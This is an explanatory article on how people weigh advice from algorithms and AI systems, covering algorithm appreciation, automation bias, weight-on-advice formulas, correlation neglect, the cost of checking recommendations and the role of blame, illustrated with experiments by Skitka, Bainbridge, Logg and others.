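# Algorithm appreciation and automation bias: when following AI advice helps and when it hides errors

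## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Algorithm appreciation is the finding that people give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labeled as coming from a person. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself, even against contrary evidence. A single instance of someone following an AI system's answer can look like either.

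Suppose a tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give her landlord. It answers thirty days, with a clear explanation of the usual rule, and she writes to the landlord that evening. Her decision could be described as sensible, because the chatbot's developers trained it on more tenancy law than any friend of hers has read, its answers to such questions are usually right, and a lawyer would have charged her for the same answer. It could also be described as a failure to check, because her lease was in a drawer and she could have found the notice period on its second page in two minutes. People will describe it the second way only if the lease sets sixty days and she owes an extra month's rent, even though she did the same thing either way.

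So the outcome of one decision is a poor guide to whether she used the advice well. That depends on how often such answers are right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easy they are to check.

### Errors, trust and reliance

If the lease requires sixty days' notice, the tenant has made a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The tenant would have made one if she had pasted the lease into the chatbot, asked what could cost her money when she left, and checked no further after a reply that mentioned a cleaning fee but not the notice period. Omission errors are probably harder for the person making them to notice, because there is no bad advice to examine.

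Skitka's *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended the response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

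Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. This advantage of about five is the net result of about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the remaining twelve. Anyone who looked only at the totals would correctly conclude that the aid helped but would not see that it also introduced new errors.

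The same experiment shows why researchers separate trust, which is an attitude toward a system, from reliance, which is acting on its output. Skitka's students guessed that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. They were too sceptical of the aid, yet they also complied with it too much, following it when an instrument on the same screen contradicted it. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid's instructions were wrong made fewer errors, but a survey of trust would have been a poor predictor of how the group behaved.

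Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when that improves the decision, and checking or rejecting it when it does not. This standard applies more to a series of decisions than to a single letter to a landlord. Verification means checking a recommendation against evidence independent of the system that made it. For example, reading the lease is a way to verify a chatbot's advice, but asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not. Researchers often test whether people verify by deliberately inserting a wrong recommendation, called a planted error, and seeing who catches it. Skitka's six wrong instructions were planted errors.

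Alberdi (2009), writing about people who work with computerised alerts, objected that the word "over-reliance" suggests a cause, and perhaps the wrong one. An organisation that thinks its staff rely too much on a machine will tend to retrain them or rewrite the procedures, but neither measure addresses every reason people make errors with computer support. It seems safest to use "over-reliance" to describe what someone did, without implying why.

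### From Meehl to algorithm appreciation

The belief that people resist algorithms goes back to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing statistical and clinical ways of forecasting how people will behave. Grove and Meehl later described the statistical forecaster as using an equation, a graph or an actuarial table, and the clinician as reaching an impression "in the head". Meehl found the statistical method at least as accurate in all but one of 20 studies, according to Aegisdottir (2006). In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies and reported that the results had overwhelmingly come out the same way.

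Clinicians did not welcome the news, and their reaction became a standard story among psychologists who study judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that decades passed before anyone tested this mistrust experimentally, and that the results were mixed. People also drew a broader lesson from the story than it supports. An expert who doubts that a formula can do her job has a professional stake in the matter, so her doubts are weak evidence about how the public treats a formula's advice.

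In process plants and on flight decks, meanwhile, automatic controls had taken over much of the routine work, and the people who used to do it now monitored the controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this division of labour leaves people with the work they are least able to do well.

Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and therefore automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring and taking over. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few moves, whereas someone out of practice may overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge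 noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to rescue an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time, and because the process is already misbehaving, ordinary skill may not be enough.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,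 may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's most far-reaching point is that operators can't be expected to check a computer that was installed because it makes certain decisions better than they can. If their judgment wasn't good enough to make those decisions, they have no clear basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". She also cited an experiment in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

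Checking an answer is not always impossible, though, and is often much easier than producing one. The tenant could not have recited the law on notice periods, but she could read her lease, and Skitka's students only had to look at a gauge. Bainbridge's problem is worst when people have no independent evidence, or when the computer works too fast or weighs too many things for anyone to follow. In the easier cases, the question is why people who could check so often don't.

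Aviation psychologists brought the term automation bias into use in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights that contained opportunities for omission and commission errors. They defined the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a shortcut instead of looking. Bainbridge had mostly been concerned with how years of watching a machine affect a person's skill, whereas Mosier and Skitka were concerned with a single decision in which a competent person has contrary evidence available and does not use it. The term is now used well beyond aviation. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI-assisted medical diagnosis and everyday chatbot use, and note that the strength of the effect seems to vary with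 the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

Psychologists of judgment, in the tradition that began with Meehl, were still studying the opposite problem, that people rely too little on algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the problem and gave some experimental evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgment over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, and researchers find it especially after people have seen the algorithm err. This preference can make forecasts less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

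Other researchers soon cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which the paper had not claimed. Logg and her co-authors note that participants in those experiments who had not yet seen the algorithm perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Their own paper studied how people respond to advice before any feedback. They gave people identical numerical advice, told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and found that people gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

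They used a measure called weight on advice (WOA), which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153, they have moved halfway, so the WOA is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a WOA of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1.

### Two different comparisons

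The findings that people shun algorithms, prefer algorithms, and follow machines into error seem contradictory mostly because the studies made different comparisons. Research on algorithm appreciation compares how people respond to an algorithm and to a human adviser, while research on automation bias compares people's behaviour with what the available evidence warranted.

The photograph in the experiment by Logg and colleagues can illustrate both terms. The man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163, so moving toward the advice was a good idea whoever had supplied it, and there was no wrong recommendation to follow. Suppose instead that the advice had been 213 pounds and the photograph had shown the man standing on a scale that read 164. A participant who moved toward 213 because the figure came from a computer would be showing automation bias. If she would have moved less for the same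 figure from other people, she would also be showing algorithm appreciation. If she would have moved just as far for other people, she would still have ignored the scale, but without favoring algorithms.

Algorithm appreciation by itself is not evidence of over-reliance, because a person can appreciate algorithms and still give their advice too little weight. In one experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 people. The researchers judged that adopting the algorithm's figure outright would have been most accurate. Participants moved about a third of the way toward it, which was further than they moved for one randomly chosen person but still much too little.

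The flight experiment compared people who had an automated aid with people who had no adviser of any kind, so it could not test Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The result shows that people who have an aid stop looking for themselves, but they might have stopped just as readily for a human co-pilot who called out the events and was wrong equally often.

Each kind of study therefore answers a limited question. An experiment that changes only the label can isolate the effect of believing that the advice comes from an algorithm, but if all the advice is good, it cannot show whether people would catch a mistake. Researchers who plant errors know the right answers, so they can count the mistakes people miss, but they also set the error rate, which may be higher than in ordinary use. Experiments that vary both the adviser and the quality of the advice separate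 the two effects, but usually in a task much simpler than real work. Field studies observe real work and can time it to the minute, but errors that nobody caught don't appear in the records unless someone rechecks the cases.

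## Theory: how much weight advice deserves, and when checking pays

Whether someone relies too much on advice depends on how much weight the advice deserved. Statisticians have a standard way to work out that weight for numerical estimates, and its simplest version assumes two estimates that are unbiased and independent. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero over many cases. Two estimates are independent if knowing that one is too high doesn't help predict whether the other is too.

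Take the man in the photograph again. A participant blends her own guess with an adviser's by putting weight w on the advice and 1 − w on her guess. The variance of a guess is its average squared error, so an accurate source has a small variance. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the blend is

(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

Raising w shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest at the point where a slight further increase would gain as much as it loses, which is where (1 − w) × own variance equals w × adviser's variance. Solving for w gives the most accurate weight on advice:

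w = own variance ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance)

If the adviser is as accurate as she is, w is 0.5 and she should split the difference. Logg and colleagues use that figure as the benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, and they cite earlier experiments in which people moved only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward the advice. The average of estimates from 314 independent people, each as accurate as she is, has 1/314 of the variance of her own estimate. The best weight is then 314/315, or about 0.997, so adopting the advice outright was very nearly the right response in their experiment with 314 estimates.

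Giving advice less weight than it deserves adds little error when the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, but it can add a lot when the adviser is much more accurate, as a very good algorithm can be. Suppose one person's typical error is 20 pounds. Averaging their guess with an equally good adviser's reduces the error to 14.1 pounds, and moving only a third of the way toward the advice reduces it to 14.9. If the advice is instead the average of 314 people's guesses, the best weight leaves an error of about 1 pound, while moving a third of the way leaves one of 13.3.

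To use the formula, people must estimate both variances, and they can get either wrong. If the participant thinks her typical error is 10 pounds when it is really 20, she will give an equally good adviser a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though she has judged the adviser correctly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants responded too little to AI predictions more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. A low weight on advice is therefore weak evidence that someone distrusts machines.

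### When the adviser shares the user's mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A chatbot and its user may have picked up the same wrong idea from the same popular article. Statisticians measure how far two errors move together by their covariance, and the best weight becomes

w = (own variance − covariance) ÷ (own variance + adviser's variance − 2 × covariance)

The effect of shared errors depends on who is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5, but averaging helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it reduces the typical error from 20 pounds to 17.3 instead of 14.1. If the adviser's typical error is only 10 pounds, the same correlation raises the best weight from 0.8 to 1, because her own guess no longer adds anything. If the adviser's typical error is 40 pounds, the correlation lowers the best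 weight from 0.2 to 0.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a crowd can be. If the errors of any two people, including the participant, have a correlation of 0.2, the best weight on the average of 314 others is still 0.997, but the typical error of the result is about 9 pounds instead of 1. Someone who believes the 314 people's errors are independent will weight their advice correctly but be much too sure of the answer.

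Economists call it correlation neglect when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much overlap can matter. One patient in a thousand has a certain disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the people who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5 percent, because so many patients are healthy that false alarms outnumber true ones. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1 percent.

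If the AI has instead learned to read the same signs as the doctor and flags exactly the patients she flags, its agreement adds no information and the probability is still 6.5 percent. If she mistakes this agreement for an independent second opinion, she will believe the probability is 83 percent and may start treatment.

The same six researchers developed the idea further in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), reported in November 2026. They model a worker who makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help. They treat the evidence as a pool of separate cues and define overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. A worker with complete correlation neglect adds the AI's evidence to her own as if the overlap were zero, so she counts the shared cues twice. She also weights the AI's evidence by a trust multiplier,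 which equals 1 when she does not discount it.

A worker who understood the overlap between her cues and the AI's, and weighted the evidence correctly, could never do worse with the AI than without it. If she neglects the overlap, a sufficiently weak AI will make her less accurate whenever the overlap exceeds 1 minus half her trust. At full trust, that means she already has more than half of the AI's cues.

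Suppose that a worker in the model is right 76 percent of the time alone, trusts the AI fully, and already has 90 percent of its cues. An AI that is right 65 percent of the time would lower her accuracy to about 75 percent. The AI begins to help her only when its own accuracy reaches about 74 percent, and above about 77 percent it is more accurate alone than with her. If she has only 10 percent of its cues, even a weak AI helps, and she continues to improve on its answers until it is right about 96 percent of the time.

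In this example she loses only about one percentage point by double counting. Overlap has a larger effect by leaving the AI little to add. But the model assumes that yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence, so it probably understates the danger of double counting in cases like the rare disease, where one redundant flag can push a doctor past the threshold for treatment.

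Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two older models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent. Complete correlation neglect did not fit the data, although the researchers could not estimate precisely how aware the workers were of the overlap. They could measure trust well, and found that the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

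This was a weak test of correlation neglect, because the estimated overlap was only 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, and counting such a small shared part twice does little damage. Radiology seems a better place to look, since the doctor and the AI may be reading the same image. In experiments by Agarwal and his co-authors, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

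The two mistakes can partly cancel out. A radiologist who counts shared evidence twice does less harm if she also discounts whatever the AI adds, so persuading her to trust the AI more could make her less accurate. The MIT researchers suggest an interface that would warn users when the AI's reasoning coincides with their own, according to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026). This would be hard to get right, because the software would need information about what the user already knows.

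### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Many decisions offer no halfway point, such as whether a doctor treats a patient or whether a tenant gives thirty or sixty days' notice. For these decisions, researchers record whether a person ends up with her first judgment or the AI's recommendation, rather than how far she moves toward the advice.

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI. She is right 70 percent of the time on her own, and the AI is right 90 percent of the time. Their errors are independent.

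| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Her first judgment right** | 630 cases: they agree on the right answer | 70 cases: switching to the AI's answer is over-reliance |
| **Her first judgment wrong** | 270 cases: keeping her own answer is under-reliance | 30 cases: they agree on the wrong answer |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the 70 cases in which she switches, and the under-reliance rate is the share of the 270 in which she does not. Suppose she switches in 60 percent of disagreements, whoever is right. Her over-reliance rate is then 60 percent, her under-reliance rate is 40 percent, and she ends up right in 820 cases.

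If she always followed the AI, her over-reliance rate would be 100 percent, but she would still be right in 900 cases. To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad. Rejecting half of the 70 wrong recommendations would gain her 35 right answers, but she would lose that gain if she also rejected 35 of the 270 right ones. An over-reliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the under-reliance rate.

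ChatBench offers some evidence on whether people can tell the difference. When GPT-4o disagreed with the workers, they followed it 70 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, still below GPT-4o's own 88.4. With the weaker Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The researchers think this is because the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

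In the 30 cases in the last cell, she ends up with the AI's wrong answer, but she had already chosen it herself. A researcher who counts every final decision that matches a wrong recommendation as over-reliance will report 72 of 100 cases instead of 42 of 70. Such differences make studies hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers have not agreed on common measures. Filling in the table also requires a first judgment made without the AI. Outside experiments, people often haven't made one, like the tenant who asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer.

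Researchers disagree more deeply about what good reliance is. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. They do not count accepting all of an accurate system's advice as appropriate, even if doing so improves a person's results. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, instead uses calibrated reliance, and judges people's behavior against the evidence about how trustworthy the system is. That standard seems more useful for practical decisions, because telling good advice from bad takes time, which is sometimes worth more than avoiding the errors.

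### When a check is worth its cost

Four numbers determine whether a check pays: the probability p that the AI's recommendation is right, the chance d that a check catches an error if there is one, the loss L from an error that gets through, and the cost c of checking. A check does some good only if the recommendation is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability (1 − p) × d. A person who cares about average costs should therefore verify when

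(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a check catches 80 percent of errors, an error costs $500, and a check takes $10 worth of someone's time. Checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 per recommendation, twice what it costs. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the same check saves only $4, so skipping it is rational and shows no bias, even though the person will follow the one recommendation in a hundred that is wrong. The check breaks even when the AI is right 97.5 percent of the time.

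People should therefore check less as an AI improves, as recruiters did in one experiment. The difficult question is whether they cut back by more than the improvement justifies. For the same reason, missing a planted error does not by itself prove that a participant acted unreasonably. If she had good reason to think errors were very rare, and checking was tedious, she may have been sensible not to check.

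For the tenant, however, the lease settles the question, so d is close to 1. If an extra month's rent is $1,500 and she values two minutes of her time at a dollar, she should check the lease unless the chatbot is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure would take even less time, but its second answer draws on the same knowledge as its first, so the errors are correlated and d is lower. If asking again catches only one error in ten, it is worth $2.50 in the $500 example.

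An AI's average accuracy can be a poor guide to p in a particular case. An AI might be right 99 percent of the time on routine cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 59 percent of the time on unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is then 95 percent. Checking 100 cases costs $1,000 and prevents $2,000 of losses, for a net gain of $1,000. But each $10 check prevents an average loss of $4 on a routine case and $164 on an unusual one. Someone who can recognize the ten unusual cases and checks only those will spend $100 to prevent $1,640 of losses, for a net gain of $1,540.

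The rule leaves out the harm checks can do. A tired or poorly trained checker will sometimes overturn a correct recommendation. If checkers overturn 3 percent of the correct recommendations in the original example, at a cost of $500 each, the value of each check falls by $14.25 to less than $6, and the check no longer pays.

### Why the savings are visible and the losses are not

In the examples so far, p was known. In practice, people have to infer it from experience, which is misleading when nobody checks the AI.

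Suppose an office receives 400 recommendations from the AI that is right 95 percent of the time, and its staff check none of them. Twenty are wrong, and most of these errors go unnoticed. For example, a customer overpays without realizing it, or a good applicant hears nothing and applies elsewhere. If only two errors surface, the AI appears to have been right 398 times out of 400, or 99.5 percent. At that accuracy a check seems worth $2, so spending $10 on it looks wasteful.

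The office has saved $4,000 by skipping 400 checks at $10 each, and its manager can see that saving in the staff's hours. Those checks would have caught 16 of the 20 errors, so skipping them has cost $8,000. The manager knows about only the two errors that surfaced, which cost $1,000, so she thinks the policy has put the office $3,000 ahead when it is $4,000 behind. She could make this mistake without being lazy or fond of machines, because she applied the right rule to too high an estimate of accuracy.

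More experience of the same kind won't correct her. Checking catches errors, and it also measures how often the AI is wrong. If the staff had checked all 400 recommendations, they would have found about 16 errors and, knowing that their checks miss one error in five, could have estimated the true number at about 20. Once they stop checking, their only evidence is the errors that surface by themselves. If the manager knew that only a tenth of errors surface, she could multiply the two she knows about by ten, but she could learn that fraction only by checking. Without checks, she would also have trouble noticing if the AI became less accurate. If its accuracy fell to 90 percent, she would probably hear of four errors instead of two, and she could easily attribute the increase to bad luck.

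Even someone who values a single check at $2 can therefore have good reason to pay for a batch of them. Checking a random 100 of the 400 recommendations would cost $1,000. If the AI were right 99.5 percent of the time, the staff would most likely find no errors. At 95 percent, they would find four on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 2 percent. The manager could use the results to judge which accuracy rate is more likely. A sample of 40 would be less useful, because at 95 percent accuracy there is about a one in five chance that the staff would find no errors and conclude that all was well.

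This kind of overconfidence depends on errors staying hidden. Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges in front of them, underrated their aid. When people notice a system's mistakes but not its correct answers, they may well trust it too little. Someone who gives up on an AI after a few bad mistakes also stops seeing evidence that could change her mind, so under-reliance can sustain itself in much the same way.

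Experiments can easily miss this kind of learning. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they use a system. They propose splitting the total effect of assistance into an immediate effect, on people using the system for the first time, and a habituation effect, the further change that comes with repeated use. Suppose a system prevents five errors per hundred decisions at first, but its users then grow careless and make three more. The total effect is still two fewer errors per hundred, but that figure alone would not show that the benefit had shrunk. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the system with people who never had it. A harmful skilling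 effect would be the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared.

### When disagreeing with the AI carries blame

A person may know exactly how accurate the AI is, have good evidence that it is wrong in the case before her, and still follow it, because the consequences for her are worse if she makes a mistake by going against its advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation. Its main example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, the safe choice, or release him, the risky one.

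The judge can make the mistake of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, or of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. Suppose the second mistake is four times as bad for society as the first. A judge who wants to minimize expected harm should then release a defendant when the risk is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty that applies only when the judge errs by going against the algorithm's recommendation. If she releases a defendant whom it recommended jailing and he commits a crime, she faces an audit or an angry press as well as the ordinary loss. If that penalty is as bad as five wrongful jailings, a recommendation to jail lowers her threshold from 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10 percent. Suppose she weighs everything, including the recommendation itself, and puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent.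 She will jail him, although releasing him would serve the public better.

A penalty for wrongly jailing someone against the algorithm's advice raises the risk threshold for jailing when the algorithm recommends release. If the penalty is equal to one more wrongful jailing, she will release defendants with a risk of up to 2/(2 + 4), or 33 percent. Under either penalty, she follows the algorithm in cases where her own information should have changed the decision.

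The penalty can also be internal. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behavior follows if people feel losses more keenly than gains and treat the recommended action as their starting point, because a mistake made after departing from it then feels like a loss they brought on themselves. In both versions the judge's beliefs about risk are correct, so better information about the algorithm's accuracy would not remove the distortion, although it might well help the office manager.

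Blame can also discourage people from checking. If the penalty for disagreeing with the AI is large enough, an employee will follow its recommendation whatever she finds, so she has no reason to check. She may also have less at stake than her employer. Suppose an error costs the company $500, but for an employee who followed the AI, the embarrassment is equivalent to losing only $50. The check that was worth $20 to the company is then worth $2 to her, and she will skip it if she also has to put in the $10 of effort.

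McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the penalty always falls on people who depart from the recommendation. In some workplaces it may fall on those who follow it, for example if a doctor would be embarrassed to defend a decision by saying that the computer recommended it. Irlenbusch's survey lists both defensive rejection of AI and excessive conformity as accountability problems. Whether people follow advice too much or too little presumably depends on whom their organization blames when things go wrong.

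When people are penalized for disagreeing with the algorithm, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing what it recommends. If judges are afraid to overrule recommendations to jail, the algorithm should make fewer of them. It could also give no recommendation in borderline cases, where its information is least useful. The judge could then use her own information without fear of contradicting a recommendation, but she would lose whatever information the algorithm had about those cases.

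Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a later experiment in which the two researchers tested selective advice in a simulated hiring task. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions. Those who received recommendations only where a person was likely to be uncertain or wrong were the most accurate, ahead of those with a purely predictive algorithm and those with no help. The result supports the case for withholding some recommendations, but the gain may have come from directing advice to where people needed it, whether or not anyone was afraid to disagree.

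## Experiments that change only the label on the advice

The formula for the best weight to give advice doesn't include whether the adviser is a person or a machine, so this should matter only as a clue to how good the advice is. Logg and colleagues tested how people use this clue by showing everyone the same numerical advice and changing only the description of its source.

### The judge-advisor procedure

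The experiments used a procedure called the judge-advisor system, which psychologists introduced in the 1990s to study how people take advice. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first. In most of the experiments, an accurate final answer earned money or a chance at a prize, so participants had a reason to use advice they thought was good.

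In one task, participants forecast where songs would stand in that week's Billboard Hot 100 chart. For "Perfect" by Ed Sheeran, the advice was fifth place. Suppose a participant first guesses 15, sees the advice and changes her forecast to 11. She has moved four places toward advice that was ten places away, so her weight on advice is

WOA = (11 − 15) ÷ (5 − 15) = 0.4

If she had moved away from the advice, to 17, the formula would give −0.2. If she had gone past it, to 3, the formula would give 1.2. The researchers counted values below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, to keep a few odd answers from distorting the average. The formula can't be used when someone's first guess already matches the advice.

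An average WOA of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40 percent of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it outright and the other six ignored it. When participants guessed the weight of the man in the photograph, their individual WOAs had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so they evidently varied widely in how much weight they gave the same advice.

The researchers also needed advice that they could truthfully attribute to either an algorithm or people, so they averaged the guesses of earlier participants. An average is both a very simple algorithm and a summary of what a group of people think. For the photograph, one group read that an algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates and arrived at 163 pounds. The other group read that 163 pounds was past participants' average estimate.

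In the song task, the two descriptions of the advice were less evenly matched. One group learned that the advice combined the forecasts of 275 other participants, while the other learned only that it came from an algorithm, and could have imagined anything from a spreadsheet to a program trained on decades of chart data. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm is, most gave sensible answers, such as a calculation or a step-by-step procedure, but those answers don't show how accurate people expect an algorithm to be.

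### Weights, songs and strangers' dates

People gave more weight to the advice with the algorithm label in every task. The table shows the average WOA for each.

| What participants estimated | Human source | Label: algorithm | Label: human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of ten songs | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| A stranger's romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
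| The same man's weight, new participants | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The first experiment had 202 participants. Those who believed that an algorithm had produced the advice also gained more confidence in their answers. Their average estimate of the chance that they were within ten pounds of the truth rose from 71 percent before the advice to 80 percent after it, while the other group's rose from 71 to 75 percent. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did. People who were more comfortable with numbers relied on it somewhat more.

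Logg and her co-authors chose romantic attraction because it was the most subjective topic they could think of. The 286 participants read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Even on this topic, participants moved their predictions further toward a forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm.

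*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results from judge-advisor experiments and provides a baseline for these figures. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The gaps in the table, between 0.12 and 0.16, are about as large as the 0.16 difference between the low-quality and high-quality descriptions. Participants probably took the word "algorithm" mainly as a sign of quality.

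Specialists in judgment and decision-making did not expect this finding. The researchers showed the attraction task to 119 academics, recruited mostly through a mailing list for the field, and asked them to predict the results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning $100. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people had given the algorithm's advice over 0.1 more weight. Senior researchers predicted no more accurately than graduate students.

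One possible explanation was that people accept an algorithm's advice when it is all they have, but would turn to a person if they could. The second photograph experiment tested this by having some participants choose between the algorithm and another participant before seeing any advice. Of these 52 people, 39 (75 percent) chose the algorithm. This was a sensible choice, since one stranger's guess at a man's weight isn't very reliable.

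A later experiment used a task from Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion, in which people estimate how a US state ranks by its number of departing airline passengers. Each of 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own.

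Participants' confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale, but their confidence was 2.86 in their own estimates and 2.53 in another participant's. The algorithm seems to have lost support because people thought better of themselves than of a stranger, which is close to what Agarwal and his co-authors found about overrated private information. The 88 percent is weaker evidence for the effect of a label, because the instructions described the algorithm as a sophisticated model that experienced analysts had built and did not praise the other participant.

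### Professionals who took little advice from anyone

The last of the main experiments compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the man's weight and then estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The advice for the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament.

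Members of the public again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either source, usually less than the 30 percent typical in research on advice. This complicates the older claim that experts reject formulas, because professionals who objected to machines in particular should have given more weight to advice from people.

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors of the probabilities for "yes" and "no". It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. The tournament forecast gave Tesla a 20 percent chance of meeting its target. Tesla missed it, so that advice scored 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Professionals and the public were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals did worse than the public when it came from an algorithm.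 The researchers concluded that ignoring good advice had made the professionals less accurate.

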